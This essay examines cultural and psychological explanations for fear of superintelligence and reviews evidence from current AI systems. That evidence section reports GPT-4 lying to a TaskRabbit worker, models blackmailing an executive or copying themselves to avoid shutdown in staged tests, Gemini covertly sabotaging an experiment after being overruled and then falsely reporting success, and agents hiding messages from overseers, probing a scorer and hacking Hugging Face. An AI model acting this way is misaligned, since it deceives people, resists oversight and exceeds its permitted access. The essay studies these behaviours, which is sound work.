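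Cave's evidence for this is a 2016 remark by the researcher Kate Crawford, that the "loudest voices" debating the dangers of superintelligence were affluent white men. But affluent white men, including Pinker and LeCun, were also among the loudest voices saying there was nothing to worry about, so loudness is a poor measure of fear. Surveys can measure the fear directly. If they show that women, poorer people and members of ethnic minorities are at least as frightened as affluent white men, Cave's explanation might still apply to the people who write essays about superintelligence, but not to the public.

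### The company as monster

The science-fiction writer Ted Chiang attributes the fear to a more recent cause. *Silicon Valley Is Turning Into Its Own Worst Fear* (Chiang, 2017) starts with Elon Musk's example of an AI that is assigned to pick strawberries and keeps improving itself until it destroys civilization and covers the Earth with strawberry fields. Chiang says most people find this variant of the paperclip story absurd, and he asks why so many technologists take it seriously.

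Chiang answers that they work for organisations that behave the same way. A technology startup tries to grow exponentially, destroy its competitors and ignore the side effects. When Uber wanted more drivers with new cars, for example, it persuaded people with bad credit to take out car loans and deducted the payments from their earnings. He says one could just as well imagine a superintelligence as a kindly genie, or as a mathematician who proves theorems nobody else can follow. Silicon Valley imagined "no-holds-barred capitalism" instead, and so created "a devil in their own image".

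Chiang also thinks the strawberry machine lacks what psychologists call insight, the ability to recognise patterns in one's own behaviour. Most adults sometimes stop and ask whether what they are doing is a good idea. He found it odd that a machine cleverer than any human wouldn't do this, until he realised that companies don't either. The people who run companies have insight, but the market doesn't reward them for using it.

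This is a plausible account of why the story appealed to rich entrepreneurs and why its machine never has enough strawberries. Some people building AI do talk in similar terms. *My cover story in Jacobin on AI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, quotes Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, who thinks solar panels and data centres will probably cover "the entire surface of the earth".

But if ruthless businessmen fear the machine because they see themselves in it, the most ruthless should be the most afraid. Facebook's motto was once "Move fast and break things", yet Chiang describes its founder, Mark Zuckerberg, as "pretty complacent about AI". Chiang mentions this to show that the warnings were not meant to distract people from what the companies are doing, because if they were, Zuckerberg would have been issuing the loudest ones. But his complacency counts just as much against Chiang's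 own explanation of the fear.

### Alexander's reply

The psychiatrist Scott Alexander replied to Chiang in *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers* (2018), on his blog, Slate Star Codex. He agrees that companies resemble imagined superintelligences, since both pursue one measure and ignore everything else people value. Facebook's employees know that people enjoy meeting their friends in person, but the company has no incentive to act on this. But Alexander argues that the similarity isn't evidence that the danger is unreal, just as calling the Pentagon's budget a black hole doesn't show that astronomers are wrong about black holes. He adds that the similarity comes from a shared mechanism, so Chiang's reasoning is like saying that fusion power is impossible because stars are the real fusion plants.

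Alexander also thinks that anyone can invent a story about projection. In his made-up example, Einstein imagined stars that suck in everything around them because superstar physicists soak up money that universities should spend on the arts. Inventing such stories can do harm in his profession. A patient says she thinks her husband hates their children, and an amateur therapist decides that she must secretly hate them herself, but the husband turns out to be abusing them.

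Chiang's premise about where the fear started is also weak. Alexander points out that Bostrom, at Oxford, and Yudkowsky, who he thinks was living in Chicago, developed the modern argument before Silicon Valley took it up. The philosopher David Chalmers and the physicist Stephen Hawking endorsed it before the technology billionaires did. Even if the fear were confined to Silicon Valley, it could still be correct. Many Hollywood celebrities campaign against global warming, but the appalling things that have happened in Hollywood are not evidence about whether carbon dioxide warms the planet.

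Several of Alexander's readers said that he had missed the point, because Chiang was attacking capitalism and using AI as an illustration. They are partly right, since most of the essay would stand even if superintelligence turned out to be extremely dangerous. But Alexander was answering a claim that Chiang did make, which is that the fears, though probably genuine, need not reflect "a real threat" and instead show that technologists can't conceive of moderation as a virtue.

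He did not answer Chiang's remark that a superintelligence could take almost any form "with equal justification", which concerns the machines rather than the people who fear them. Bostrom would reply with instrumental convergence, since a mathematician who wanted to prove as many theorems as possible would also want more computers. According to Notre Dame's *Ted Chiang Publishes Article in New Yorker, Appears on Ezra Klein Show*, Chiang later examined the assumptions behind the idea of an intelligence explosion and found it less plausible the more closely he looked. He still held that most fears about technology are really fears about "how capitalism will use technology".

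Chiang's comparison can even make the danger seem more real. The Jacobin post argues that companies are already good at continuing risky projects that others want stopped. It predicts that an AI powerful enough to threaten humanity would probably be the most valuable thing in existence, so unplugging it might be harder than unplugging the New York Stock Exchange. Companies are also the nearest thing to a working example of the orthogonality thesis. Thousands of intelligent employees, most of them decent, can together pursue an aim that few of them would choose. Anyone who accepts Chiang's view of companies has less reason to assume that an intelligent machine would stop to reflect.

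### Slaves, servants and workers

Dihal's *Enslaved Minds*, a chapter on robot uprisings and slave revolts, starts from the observation that people who have achieved a life of ease have done so by handing their work to an exploited underclass. Her three examples from fiction are Čapek's *R.U.R.*, the film *Blade Runner* (1982), and Jo Walton's *Thessaly* novels, in which people try to build Plato's ideal city.

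In Glass Bead's *Machines and the Ethics of Miscegenation*, the literary scholar Louis Chude-Sokei says that stories about rebellious machines grew directly out of nineteenth-century fears of slave reprisals and colonial resistance, and out of the terror of workers' uprisings in that century and the next. He thinks the connection has become so familiar that people no longer notice it. In 1931 the American engineer S. M. Kinter presented a machine called Rastus Robot, "the mechanical negro". David Levy, a chess master and AI expert, later predicted that the arrival of lifelike robots would feel as though "hordes of people" had immigrated from an unknown land.

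The association between slaves and machines is much older than modern slavery. Aristotle called the slave a living tool and said that masters would not need slaves if shuttles could weave by themselves. According to Resenha Crítica's *AI Narratives*, a review of a book of essays, the historian E. R. Truitt found that medieval writers imagined artificial beings that spied, guarded boundaries and served as slaves.

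This history explains why the machine in so many of these stories rebels rather than breaking down or leaving. It also explains why people both depend on the machine and dread it. In 1820 Jefferson, who owned hundreds of slaves, wrote of slavery that "we have the wolf by the ear" and can neither hold him nor safely let him go. People who want a superintelligence to do all their work, and who wonder what would happen if they lost control of it, are in a similar position.

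The slave-revolt reading fits resentful machines like Radius much better than indifferent ones. The people Jefferson enslaved had families and wishes that slavery trampled on. The paperclip machine has no such grievance, and Omohundro's chess robot would resist even an owner who treated it perfectly. Removing every trace of slavery from Omohundro's lecture would not weaken its argument.

If memories of slavery and empire produced the fear, countries that had neither should tell fewer stories about robot revolts. Čapek's own country is hard to classify. The Czechs had no overseas colonies, but the lords of Bohemia could demand forced labour, or *robota*, from their peasants until 1848, and Čapek wrote his play three years after the Russian Revolution. Chude-Sokei's list of causes includes workers' uprisings, so it covers Čapek, but it also covers almost every industrial country, which makes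 the claim hard to refute. A better test would compare the number of such stories before and after real uprisings.

Chude-Sokei also draws on Afrofuturism, a tradition of art and thought that imagines the future from the experience of Black people. He writes that the world has already ended once for people whose ancestors were abducted and enslaved, and that Black responses to talk of apocalypse often have "a familiarity that verges on blasé". This agrees with Cave's guess that people outside the elite might be less alarmed. But people whose ancestors lost to a technologically superior power could also have more reason to worry about meeting another.

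### The end of the world

Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion, hears something older in popular writing about AI. Geraci (2008), in *Apocalyptic AI*, identifies three features of early Jewish and Christian writing about the end of the world, and finds all of them in popular books on robotics and AI:

1. **Alienation.** The writer feels out of place in the present world. For some AI enthusiasts, the trouble is a body that tires, forgets and dies.
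2. **A new world.** God will establish a heavenly kingdom. In the newer version, intelligent machines will transform the universe.
3. **New bodies.** Believers will receive purified bodies fit for that kingdom. The roboticist Hans Moravec and the inventor Ray Kurzweil expect people to copy their minds into machines.

The Social Science Research Council adds that in both kinds of story a period of upheaval has to come before the new Eden. The anthropologist Beth Singler reached similar conclusions in a 2019 article on hope and despair about AI, based on fieldwork, online and in person, among groups that expect a superintelligence. She has also written about Roko's basilisk, a 2010 thought experiment from an internet forum that imagines a future superintelligence punishing everyone who knew it might exist and didn't help to build it. Singler compares this to Pascal's wager, the argument that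 it is prudent to believe in God in case he exists.

Novelists had noticed the resemblance long before. Hipple retells Fredric Brown's short story "Answer" (1954), in which engineers connect the computers of ninety-six billion planets and ask whether there is a God. "Yes, now there is a God," the machine replies, and lightning strikes down the man who reaches for the switch.

The religious reading helps explain why so many predictions about superintelligence allow only paradise or extinction, as I. J. Good's did in 1959, even though most new technologies have had mixed results. But it explains the hope better than the fear. Geraci's main examples are enthusiasts who look forward to the machines. Yudkowsky and Soares expect nobody to be saved, whereas in the Book of Revelation the faithful go on to live in the New Jerusalem.

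Geraci claims in *The Popular Appeal of Apocalyptic AI* that these beliefs are "the result of pervasive Judaeo-Christian apocalyptic beliefs". If so, they should be rarer among people who grew up in other traditions. Finding them equally common in places where few people know the Bible would be evidence against this, although Hollywood films might have spread them there. People can keep the shape of a story after they stop believing it, so the fact that many AI researchers are atheists doesn't count against his claim.

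Geraci, in *Engineering Prophecies*, doubts that godlike machines are coming, partly because prophetic books "don't have much track record at producing apocalyptic outcomes". That record is a reason to be wary of anyone who names a date. It is weaker evidence against predictions of human extinction, which have all been wrong so far, because nobody would be left to record a correct one.

### Monster theory

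Jeffrey Jerome Cohen, a scholar of medieval literature, proposed in 1996 that the monsters a society invents show what it fears and desires. Ahmed Tlili, who studies educational technology in Beijing, applies each of Cohen's seven theses to AI in *Between Fear and Desire, the "Monster" Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2025). One thesis is that fear of the monster is really fear of the self, and Tlili finds several such fears. Some people feel incompetent because they can't use the new tools. Biased programs remind people of their own prejudices, and relying on a machine every day reminds them of their weaknesses. He suggests that stories of rogue AI often reflect "a fear of our own destructive capabilities".

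Some of these observations are convincing. A teacher who resists chatbots may well be afraid of looking foolish in front of her pupils. But she could have that fear without ever thinking about extinction, and Tlili presents no data connecting the two. It is also hard to think of an observation that would count against the theory, because Cohen's monsters are objects of desire as well as fear, so AI counts as a monster whether people fear it or welcome it.

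Cohen's method also suits vampires better than machines. Vampires don't exist, so a critic can go straight to what they mean. A critic who treats superintelligence the same way assumes, without arguing for it, that no such machine will arrive. Historians can learn a great deal about medieval Europe from the monsters in its travellers' tales, but some of those monsters were real animals, such as crocodiles.

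### Whom the warnings serve

A more hostile account concerns what people gain by issuing the warnings. In *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, published in December 2025, James O'Sullivan, who teaches digital humanities in Cork, observes that the loudest prophets of superintelligence "are those building the very systems they warn against". He thinks that talk of extinction makes a company's products sound immensely powerful, which helps to justify the company's price, and makes its leaders look like the only people who can be trusted with such power.

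O'Sullivan says the warnings also draw attention away from people AI already harms. He mentions warehouse workers whose every movement an algorithm directs, and a largely Black neighbourhood of Memphis where Musk's AI company pollutes the air. He complains that President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which Trump revoked in January 2025, placed its strictest duties on the makers of very large models, and that Britain set up a government body to study extreme risks.

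The companies explain themselves differently. Altman has written that OpenAI's mission is to ensure that AGI "benefits all of humanity", and the company's 2018 charter promises to stop competing with any careful project that comes close to building AGI first, and to help it instead. Anthropic describes its position as a bet that, if powerful AI is coming regardless, people will be safer with safety-focused developers at the front. O'Sullivan replies that every competitor can say the same, so that "Speed becomes safety, and caution becomes recklessness."

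Both accounts predict that the companies will warn about AI while continuing to build it, so that behaviour can't show which account is right. Sacrifices are better evidence. O'Sullivan points to November 2023, when OpenAI's board dismissed Altman over a lack of candour. Employees threatened to leave, Microsoft offered to hire them, and within days Altman was back and most of the board had gone. Coxon's resignation from Anthropic before his shares vested supports the other account. Amodei's call for a slower pace is harder to interpret. A slowdown would cost Anthropic sales, but it might also protect the company's position near the front from new rivals.

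O'Sullivan traces the idea of superintelligence to the 1950s, when Cold War strategy met the theory of computing. In 1863, Butler had already written about machines that would rule people. The charge that the fear serves to promote companies can therefore at most explain why it has become so prominent in recent years.

Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested the claim about distraction in three experiments published in 2025. Some of their 10,800 American and British participants read headlines about AI as a threat to human existence. These readers became more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about immediate harms such as bias. The result counts against O'Sullivan on ordinary readers, but the experiments did not measure what governments choose to regulate, which was his other complaint.

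If his charge is right, it also gives people more reason to worry. A company that exaggerates a danger to raise money may drop its precautions to make money, which makes it the wrong company to manage any danger that is real.

Some of those who warn about superintelligence have little to sell, so people can consult them as a patient might consult a second surgeon who won't be paid for the operation. Hinton, who left Google in 2023 so that he could talk freely about the dangers, and Bengio, who had spent his career at a university, are both seriously worried. Newport has no AI company to defend either, but he isn't seriously worried.

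## Where a machine's motives could come from: evidence from current systems

Hinton and Newport may both be sincere, but they can't both be right about the machines. Although nobody can examine a superintelligence, researchers can study today's AI systems, some of which have lied, cheated and broken into other people's computers, and ask what those systems were trying to achieve.

### Three places a motive could come from

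Selection is the oldest explanation for where a machine's motives could come from. Butler and Hendrycks expected competition to favour the machines that spread best, whatever people wanted from them. Training has a similar effect much faster, because a program rewards some of a system's actions and those actions become more common. In Jack Clark's example, a boat went in circles because circling scored points.

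Omohundro and Russell instead trace self-protection to the goal itself, and expect a machine with a task to protect itself even if nobody rewarded it for doing so. Hinton made this argument briefly in Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026), saying that an agent able to set its own subgoals "will realize that it needs to survive".

A machine's motives could also come from imitation, which Omohundro had little reason to consider in 2008. Language models learn from human writing, which includes many stories about machines that refuse to be switched off. A model facing shutdown might resist as HAL does in *2001: A Space Odyssey* because that is how such stories usually go.

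| Source of the motive | A machine should misbehave when | It should stop when |
|---|---|---|
| Selection | Training has rewarded misbehaviour, even by accident | Training rewards something else |
| Pursuit of a goal | Misbehaviour helps with the task | Misbehaviour no longer helps |
| Imitation | The situation resembles one in which characters misbehave | The machine has read different stories, or takes a different part |

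These explanations can overlap, since training might reward a model for pursuing goals in a way it first picked up from novels. But they lead to different predictions, so experiments can help separate them.

### The worker who solved the captcha

A well-known story about a machine with a plan of its own concerns GPT-4, a language model that OpenAI released in March 2023. Harari told it on the American talk show *Morning Joe* in 2024. Testers gave GPT-4 some captchas, the puzzles of warped letters that keep programs out of websites. It couldn't solve them, so it asked for help from a worker on TaskRabbit, a site for hiring people to do odd jobs. The worker asked whether it was a robot. GPT-4 said it wasn't and claimed to have a vision impairment, and the worker believed it.

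From the start, retellings of the story focused on the hiring. Boing Boing's *GPT-4 hires subcontractors to get around captcha* (2023) marvelled at what an AI could do with some cash and TaskRabbit. Its *AI is either going to save us or kill us or both* (2024) quoted The New Yorker's version, in which a captcha blocks the AI's way and it finds "a work-around". Alignment Research Center, which ran the test, published the transcript in *The TaskRabbit example*, which differs from Harari's account at several points.

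| Part of the story | Harari's version | The transcript |
|---|---|---|
| The idea of hiring someone | GPT-4's own | The researchers told it to hire a human and gave it a TaskRabbit account |
| Its disguise | Not mentioned | They also gave it a false name, Mary Brown, and a debit card with 250 dollars |
| Getting stuck | Not mentioned | It planned to pass the puzzle to another copy of itself, and a researcher replaced this with a hint to ask the worker |
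| The lie | GPT-4's own | GPT-4's own |
| The result | The worker solved the captcha | The worker solved two, but the second had expired by the time GPT-4 entered the answer |

The researchers gave GPT-4 the overall objective of replicating itself and adapting, because they wanted to find out whether it could. A researcher also did the typing and clicking, though GPT-4 decided what to type, including a five-star review and a 10 per cent tip.

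GPT-4 lied when it told the worker that it had a vision impairment. The researchers had asked it to reason in writing, and just before it answered the worker it wrote, "I should not reveal that I am a robot." Nobody had told it to write this, although giving it a woman's name and sending it to deal with strangers didn't encourage honesty. Quanta Magazine argues that a chatbot produces whatever text is plausible, and that a vision impairment is a plausible reason for Mary Brown to need help. That explains the choice of excuse, which was also close to the truth, since the prompt said that GPT-4 couldn't process images. It doesn't explain away the lie, which served the task GPT-4 had been given. So the episode is weak evidence that GPT-4 was pursuing a goal, with human writing supplying the words, and no evidence that it had a goal of its own.

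People who correct such stories can get them wrong too. Quanta Magazine had to change its account of the researchers' role four days after publication, and the article still says that OpenAI's researchers wrote the instructions.

The same article examines a story that Hinton told at the Royal Institution in London in July 2025. A chatbot learned that researchers were going to replace it, and they found that it had copied itself to another server. Hinton concluded that "this thing really doesn't want to be shut down". The article compares this with transcripts from Apollo Research, a company that tests AI systems. Apollo's researchers had told the model to promote renewable energy "at all cost" and that nothing else mattered. They then showed it an email saying that the company was dropping that aim and shutting it down, and the email also explained how it might copy itself. (Hinton said he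 had relied on a paragraph in one of Anthropic's own reports.)

Quanta Magazine concludes that the chatbot didn't care about being shut down until a human told it to. But on this account, the researchers told it to care about renewable energy, and copying itself let it keep promoting that goal. Russell's coffee robot protects itself for the same reason. The transcripts therefore fit Hinton's argument about subgoals quite well, but not his remark that such systems "want to survive like we do".

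Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, told the magazine that the subgoal argument misdescribes intelligence, because someone fetching a cup of coffee doesn't first try to gather the world's resources and make sure nobody can stop him. She is right about people, who have other goals and have to live with their neighbours. Apollo told the model that nothing else mattered, so its test shows how a model behaves without such considerations. It doesn't show that models lack them in ordinary use.

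### The blackmail test

In June 2025 Anthropic published a much larger study, the source of the blackmail test that its researchers later used to try out the J-lens. TechTalks' *Anthropic research shows the insider threat of agentic misalignment* (2025) describes stress tests in simulated companies, where the model controlled an email account. In the main one, the blackmail test, an unfaithful executive plans to shut the model down.

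Willison notes in *Agentic Misalignment* that Anthropic had already reported such blackmail by Claude Opus 4, and that the new study covered 16 models to show that the problem wasn't limited to Claude. Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash each attempted blackmail in 96 per cent of runs, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and xAI's Grok 3 Beta in 80 per cent, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79 per cent.

Anthropic's researchers contrived the scene by putting a threat and a secret side by side in a handful of emails and closing off less harmful options. They acknowledged part of this, comparing it to Chekhov's rule that a gun on the wall in the first act has to go off later. The rates are therefore almost useless for estimating how often an AI office assistant would blackmail anyone.

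Comparisons between versions of the test are more useful, because every version was equally contrived. When the researchers removed both the threat of replacement and the conflict between the model's goal and the company's, most models did no harm at all, as we would expect if the models had been pursuing a goal. In another version, the replacement model shared the old model's goal and would carry on its work. Bostrom listed this as a case where a machine would have little reason to protect itself, yet every model tested in this version attempted blackmail at least some of the time.

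This result favours the explanation that the system was imitating threatened computers in films, which resist being replaced. An agent that cared only about its task would have let its successor take over. Training might also have produced some preference for staying in operation.

Models also behaved worse when they took the situation to be real. Claude Opus 4 attempted blackmail in about 55 per cent of the runs in which it said it believed the situation was real, and in about 7 per cent of those in which it said it was in a test. According to The Jerusalem Post, other companies' models showed the same tendency and often ignored explicit instructions not to cause harm. A model that was only acting out a scene might be expected to misbehave more when it knew that nobody could get hurt. But Opus 4 might also have worked out what its examiners hoped to see.

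### Playing a part

A year later, Anthropic's *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) considered three explanations for the blackmail. Training in good behaviour might have rewarded blackmail by mistake, blackmail might have been a side effect of training for other skills, or the training in good behaviour might have left a gap, so that Claude fell back on what it had learned from reading. The first two explanations are forms of selection and the third is imitation.

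Most of Claude's training in good behaviour had consisted of conversations, and almost none had put it in charge of tools such as an email account. The researchers concluded that this gap was largely responsible for its behaviour in the test. They think Claude took the prompt for the opening of a dramatic story and acted as it expected an AI in such a story to act. Further training with rewards improved its conduct, which counts against both forms of selection.

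One of their tests supports this directly. In another scenario, where the model could sabotage cancer research, they changed only the AI's name. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved considerably more when the AI was not called Claude, although misbehaving would have served a goal equally well under any name. It still misbehaved quite often as Claude, so the name explained only part of its conduct.

Researchers trained models on invented stories about AIs that behaved well, none written to resemble the tests. Training on a large set of these stories, along with documents about Anthropic's written principles for Claude, reduced the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 per cent.

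Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says* quotes the company's conclusion that the original source of the behaviour was "internet text that portrays AI as evil and ...". The experiment doesn't establish this, because good stories might improve a model whose bad behaviour came from somewhere else, just as aspirin cures headaches that weren't caused by a lack of aspirin. To show that such text was the cause, researchers would have to train similar models with and without it.

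Some other kinds of training were more effective than stories. Training Claude on about 10,000 examples of an AI turning down similar temptations cut its average misbehaviour rate across three tests only from 22 to 15 per cent, but the rate fell to about 3 per cent when the examples also gave good reasons for refusing. A much smaller set of conversations in which Claude advised people about their own ethical dilemmas worked just as well.

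The Next Web (2026) concluded that the model had learned a pattern and the test matched it, so its behavior could be explained without assuming it had goals. This is a reasonable account of why Claude wrote that particular email, but the executive would have received the same threat whether or not the model had goals.

### Whether frightening stories make machines worse

A model can pick up a bad character from material that contains no stories. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Jan Betley and colleagues (2025) gave OpenAI's GPT-4o extra training on 6,000 programming requests, with sample answers in which the assistant supplied code with a security flaw and didn't mention it. They then asked the model a selected set of questions on other subjects, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. It gave malicious answers about 20 per cent of the time, saying, for example, that AI should enslave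 humans. The original GPT-4o never did.

In a second version, the requests asked for flawed code for a computer-security class. The answers were the same, but the effect disappeared, so the flawed code alone didn't cause it. A likelier explanation is that the model was learning what sort of assistant would secretly plant flaws, and people who write about such characters usually give them other vices too. However, the strength of the effect varied widely between models, and the experiment tested extra training, not the initial training on ordinary text.

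In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested how training text about AI affects a language model. They trained four models from scratch, each on more than 500 billion tokens (words or word fragments), and varied only the material about AI. One model was trained on ordinary web text. For another, they removed nearly everything about AI, along with unflattering portrayals of other intelligent machines and creatures. The remaining two were trained on ordinary text plus about 1 per cent of invented documents in which AIs faced a temptation. The AIs gave in to it in one model's documents and resisted it in the other's.

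The researchers then gave each model thousands of choices between two options. In one, an AI is designing its successor and can make the successor loyal to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to the AI's own. The invented documents covered situations like those in the first set of questions, but not like those in these choices.

| What the model read about AI | Harmful choices on situations the documents covered | Harmful choices on other situations |
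|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Almost nothing | 31% | 22% |
| Extra documents about badly behaved AIs | 51% | 40% |
| Extra documents about well-behaved AIs | 9% | 6% |

The ordinary text made the models worse by 14 points on one set of questions and 18 on the other. Nobody can tell how much of that was due to frightening fiction, because the filter also removed news, technical papers and friendly discussion of AI.

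The extra bad examples, which amounted to about as much text as 40,000 novels, raised the rate of harmful choices by only 6 percentage points in the situations they described and not at all in others. After the later training that turns such a model into a chatbot, the model trained on the bad examples made fewer harmful choices than the one trained on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that a fault may be easier to remove in later training if the model already displays it clearly. The good examples had a larger and more lasting effect. When prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on them chose harmfully 9 per cent of the time after later training, against 34 per cent for the model trained on ordinary text.

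These were small models, far behind the leading ones, and the researchers could afford to train each version only once. Choosing between two options in a quiz is also different from acting. A person who picks the honest answer on an ethics exam may still cheat on his taxes, and a model's answers may likewise not match its actions.

Even so, the results are some guide for people who write about dangerous machines. One more novel about a murderous computer will make no detectable difference to any future model. A developer who worries about the combined effect of such novels can add better examples to the training text, which worked far better here than censoring the bad ones. Many of the good documents described an AI that considered doing harm and decided against it, so they had to include the temptation. Asimov's robot stories, in which the machines have rules and the trouble comes from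 applying them, may be closer to what a developer wants than training text with no robot stories at all.

Writers also have reasons to describe dangers, and the public would be less informed if they stopped. A six-point rise in a quiz is not strong enough evidence to justify stopping them because of how their writing might affect machines.

### Machines with scruples

Newer models have mostly stopped blackmailing the imaginary executive, but they disobey in other ways. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) looked for failures in models from six companies. In one invented scenario, an AI agent works on a research project at an AI company, and the team plans an experiment that will make a model less able to report on its inner states. The agent has objected because it thinks the model could no longer say that it withdraws its consent. The project's leader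 has overruled the agent.

Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered with the experiment in 19 of 20 runs and hid what it had done in 11 of them. In one run, it reasoned that the team would just restart the job if it cancelled it, so it secretly made sure the experiment would change nothing, then reported success. It admitted this only when the leader asked precise questions. One other model acted secretly, in a single run. The other ten models never acted secretly in 200 runs, but most of them sometimes stopped or altered the experiment without permission and told the team.

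Of the five pictures of the machine's motive, the closest to this is the kindly keeper who overrides people because it thinks it knows better, though the fit is imperfect because the agent is looking after another machine. It isn't avenging itself or trying to rule, and it has nothing to gain from the outcome.

In another scenario, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 worked on the laptop of a company founder who was misleading his investors. In one run it helped him and altered a record of money he had paid himself. In another run it went behind his back to warn a lawyer, and later the investors, after he had told it to stop. This inconsistency is a reason not to infer a motive from any single transcript.

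Lynch and colleagues warn that they were deliberately searching for failures and had adjusted the scenes to suit particular models. A low failure rate may therefore only mean that they hadn't found a scene in which that model fails. They also warn that twenty runs are too few to rank the models. In 12 of its 20 runs, Gemini 3.1 Pro's output mentioned that it might be in a test, more often than any other model's, and the researchers can't tell whether this affected its behavior.

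### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems in an incident that nobody had scripted. OpenAI had been testing the hacking skills of tens of thousands of agents. Each had to obtain a piece of data that would prove it had broken into a target in a prescribed way. The test's makers had unknowingly included some tasks that nobody could complete.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes what outside researchers found when OpenAI gave them access. Two people from METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, worked with Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, had discovered a way to leave one another messages. One agent wrote in its private reasoning, "OH MY GOD! There is a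 shared message board". Over the following days the agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

In a summary published under the same title, Greenblatt (2026) says that within four hours the AIs had a way to produce the right answers without doing the tasks, but they didn't trust it. They believed the automatic scorer would also check how they had got the answers and fail any that had cheated, so they tried to find out how it worked in order to fool it. OpenAI wasn't running such a check. The attack on Hugging Face grew out of that search, and about 700 of them joined in.

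It took more than a month to establish why OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. iTnews' *Paranoid OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face to hide benchmark cheating* reports that OpenAI's first account, on 21 July, said the agents had been after the solutions to the test. METR found that they mostly wanted to understand the scorer. The correction came from the agents' written reasoning, and an investigator who looked only at the break-in could easily have reached OpenAI's first conclusion.

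LeCun's defence, that the agents were doing exactly what people had asked, is therefore only partly right. They were trying to pass, as instructed, but many recognised that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task and did it anyway. At least one refused, reasoning that the activity was malicious.

The imagined machine these agents most resemble is Omohundro's chess robot, which harms people in pursuit of a goal as dull as winning at chess. The agents showed little interest in people. Greenblatt reports that they seldom seemed to want to deceive humans, and that their tricks were aimed at the scorer. A LessWrong commenter on *Brief independent investigation* was struck that such capable agents should work so resourcefully towards an uninteresting goal and care so little what the people who set it had wanted. The agents also recall HAL, whose trouble, like theirs, began with orders he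 couldn't carry out properly.

Some AI agents deliberately ended their own runs, giving up any chance of passing, so that the others could learn how the scoring worked. Whatever their motive, it wasn't the determination to stay switched on that drives Skynet in the Terminator films.

The break-in fits the goal-pursuit explanation better than any of the researchers' staged experiments do, because no one had told the agents that nothing else mattered. It also fits selection. If a company repeatedly rewards a model for passing a test, the model may come to care about passing rather than about the skill the test was meant to measure, as some students do. Imitation explains less here. Human writing includes plenty of cheating, and the agents sounded human enough, but few stories are about computers that care about their test scores.

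Nobody has yet shown how the agents acquired this motive. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR had already urged companies to investigate what "motives" lay behind such incidents and how training had produced them. OpenAI limited this inquiry to the period from 26 June to 13 July, although agents had been using hidden message boards in training since May. The investigators had six days on the premises and far more text than they could read, so they relied on AI systems to analyse most of it, and they describe these systems as often unreliable. OpenAI could also remove confidential details from the published report, though the investigators say it removed nothing important to their conclusions without saying so.

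OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* attributes the incident mainly to a research prototype that the company never intended to release. Greenblatt attributes roughly 5 per cent of the activity to GPT-5.6 Sol, another OpenAI model. One of METR's investigators, writing in a personal capacity on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called the incident "a major warning shot" and thought it might be the last.

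One LessWrong reader wanted the refusing agent's name published, so that later models would read about it and might follow its example. Another thought this would matter "about one gazillionth" as much as any decision by the people who build the models. A single name probably would matter very little, though Tice's results suggest that a few million examples of such refusals would be worth having.

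### From these systems to a superintelligence

Ezequiel Di Paolo, a cognitive scientist in the Basque Country, thinks no current system has a motive in the full sense. A living cell has to take in food to keep itself going, and has to keep the rest of the world out or it will dissolve. Because it is always at risk, some things are good for it and others bad. A chatbot's existence doesn't depend on what it writes, so in his view nothing matters to it. A machine that really cared about surviving would put survival before its work. Di Paolo used to ask his students whether they wanted such a robot, since it would refuse to be sent to Mars.

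This argument is a good answer to the claim that Claude blackmailed anyone because it was afraid to die, but it doesn't do much to answer the fear of indifferent machines, which never depended on their caring about themselves. The agents at Hugging Face damaged a real company while some of them gave up their own runs. Mitchell, who shares most of Di Paolo's doubts, said that models with access to someone's bank account could do catastrophic harm "even if they're just role-playing".

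The experiments show that people have now built machines that do harm in pursuit of an ordinary goal, which Omohundro's critics could reasonably have doubted anybody would do. It is much harder to predict how often later machines will cause such harm, because their makers keep changing the training. After Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on situations like the blackmail test, its blackmail rate fell almost to zero, but it still misbehaved in unfamiliar situations more often than later models did.

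The influence of stories may also be temporary. Today's models first read an enormous amount of human writing, then practise tasks for rewards. If a superintelligence did far more of this practice, stories about HAL might matter less, and whatever its training had rewarded might matter more. The worst behaviour so far outside a staged scene came from agents trying to pass a test, and much of this practice consists of passing tests.

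Every model in these studies was also too weak to keep what it took. Today, people would probably find and shut down an agent that broke into a company's computers. Researchers can't test the case that worries Yudkowsky and Soares, a machine strong enough to win. They can only tell a weaker machine that it would win, and it might not believe them.

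## What makes a machine mind frightening: psychological experiments

Psychologists can't show volunteers a machine powerful enough to defeat humanity, so they use substitutes such as a film of a robot or a paragraph about an imaginary computer. They then change one detail and see whether the reaction changes. The detail is often one on which the imagined machines differ, such as the ability to feel, which AM has and the paperclip machine lacks.

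### Doing and feeling

*Dimensions of Mind Perception* (Gray, Gray and Wegner, 2007) reports an online survey in which people compared the minds of characters such as a baby, a robot and God. The answers varied along two dimensions. Agency is the capacity to plan, act and control oneself, and experience is the capacity to feel things such as pain, hunger and fear. People rated the robot as having a fair amount of agency and almost no experience, and God as having much more agency than experience.

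Two of the researchers, Gray and Wegner, then used the distinction to explain the uncanny valley in *Feeling robots and human zombies* (2012). In 1970 the Japanese roboticist Masahiro Mori had warned designers that people like robots more as the robots become more humanlike, but are repelled by robots that are almost human. Gray and Wegner suspected that a humanlike face is unnerving because it makes a machine look as if it can feel.

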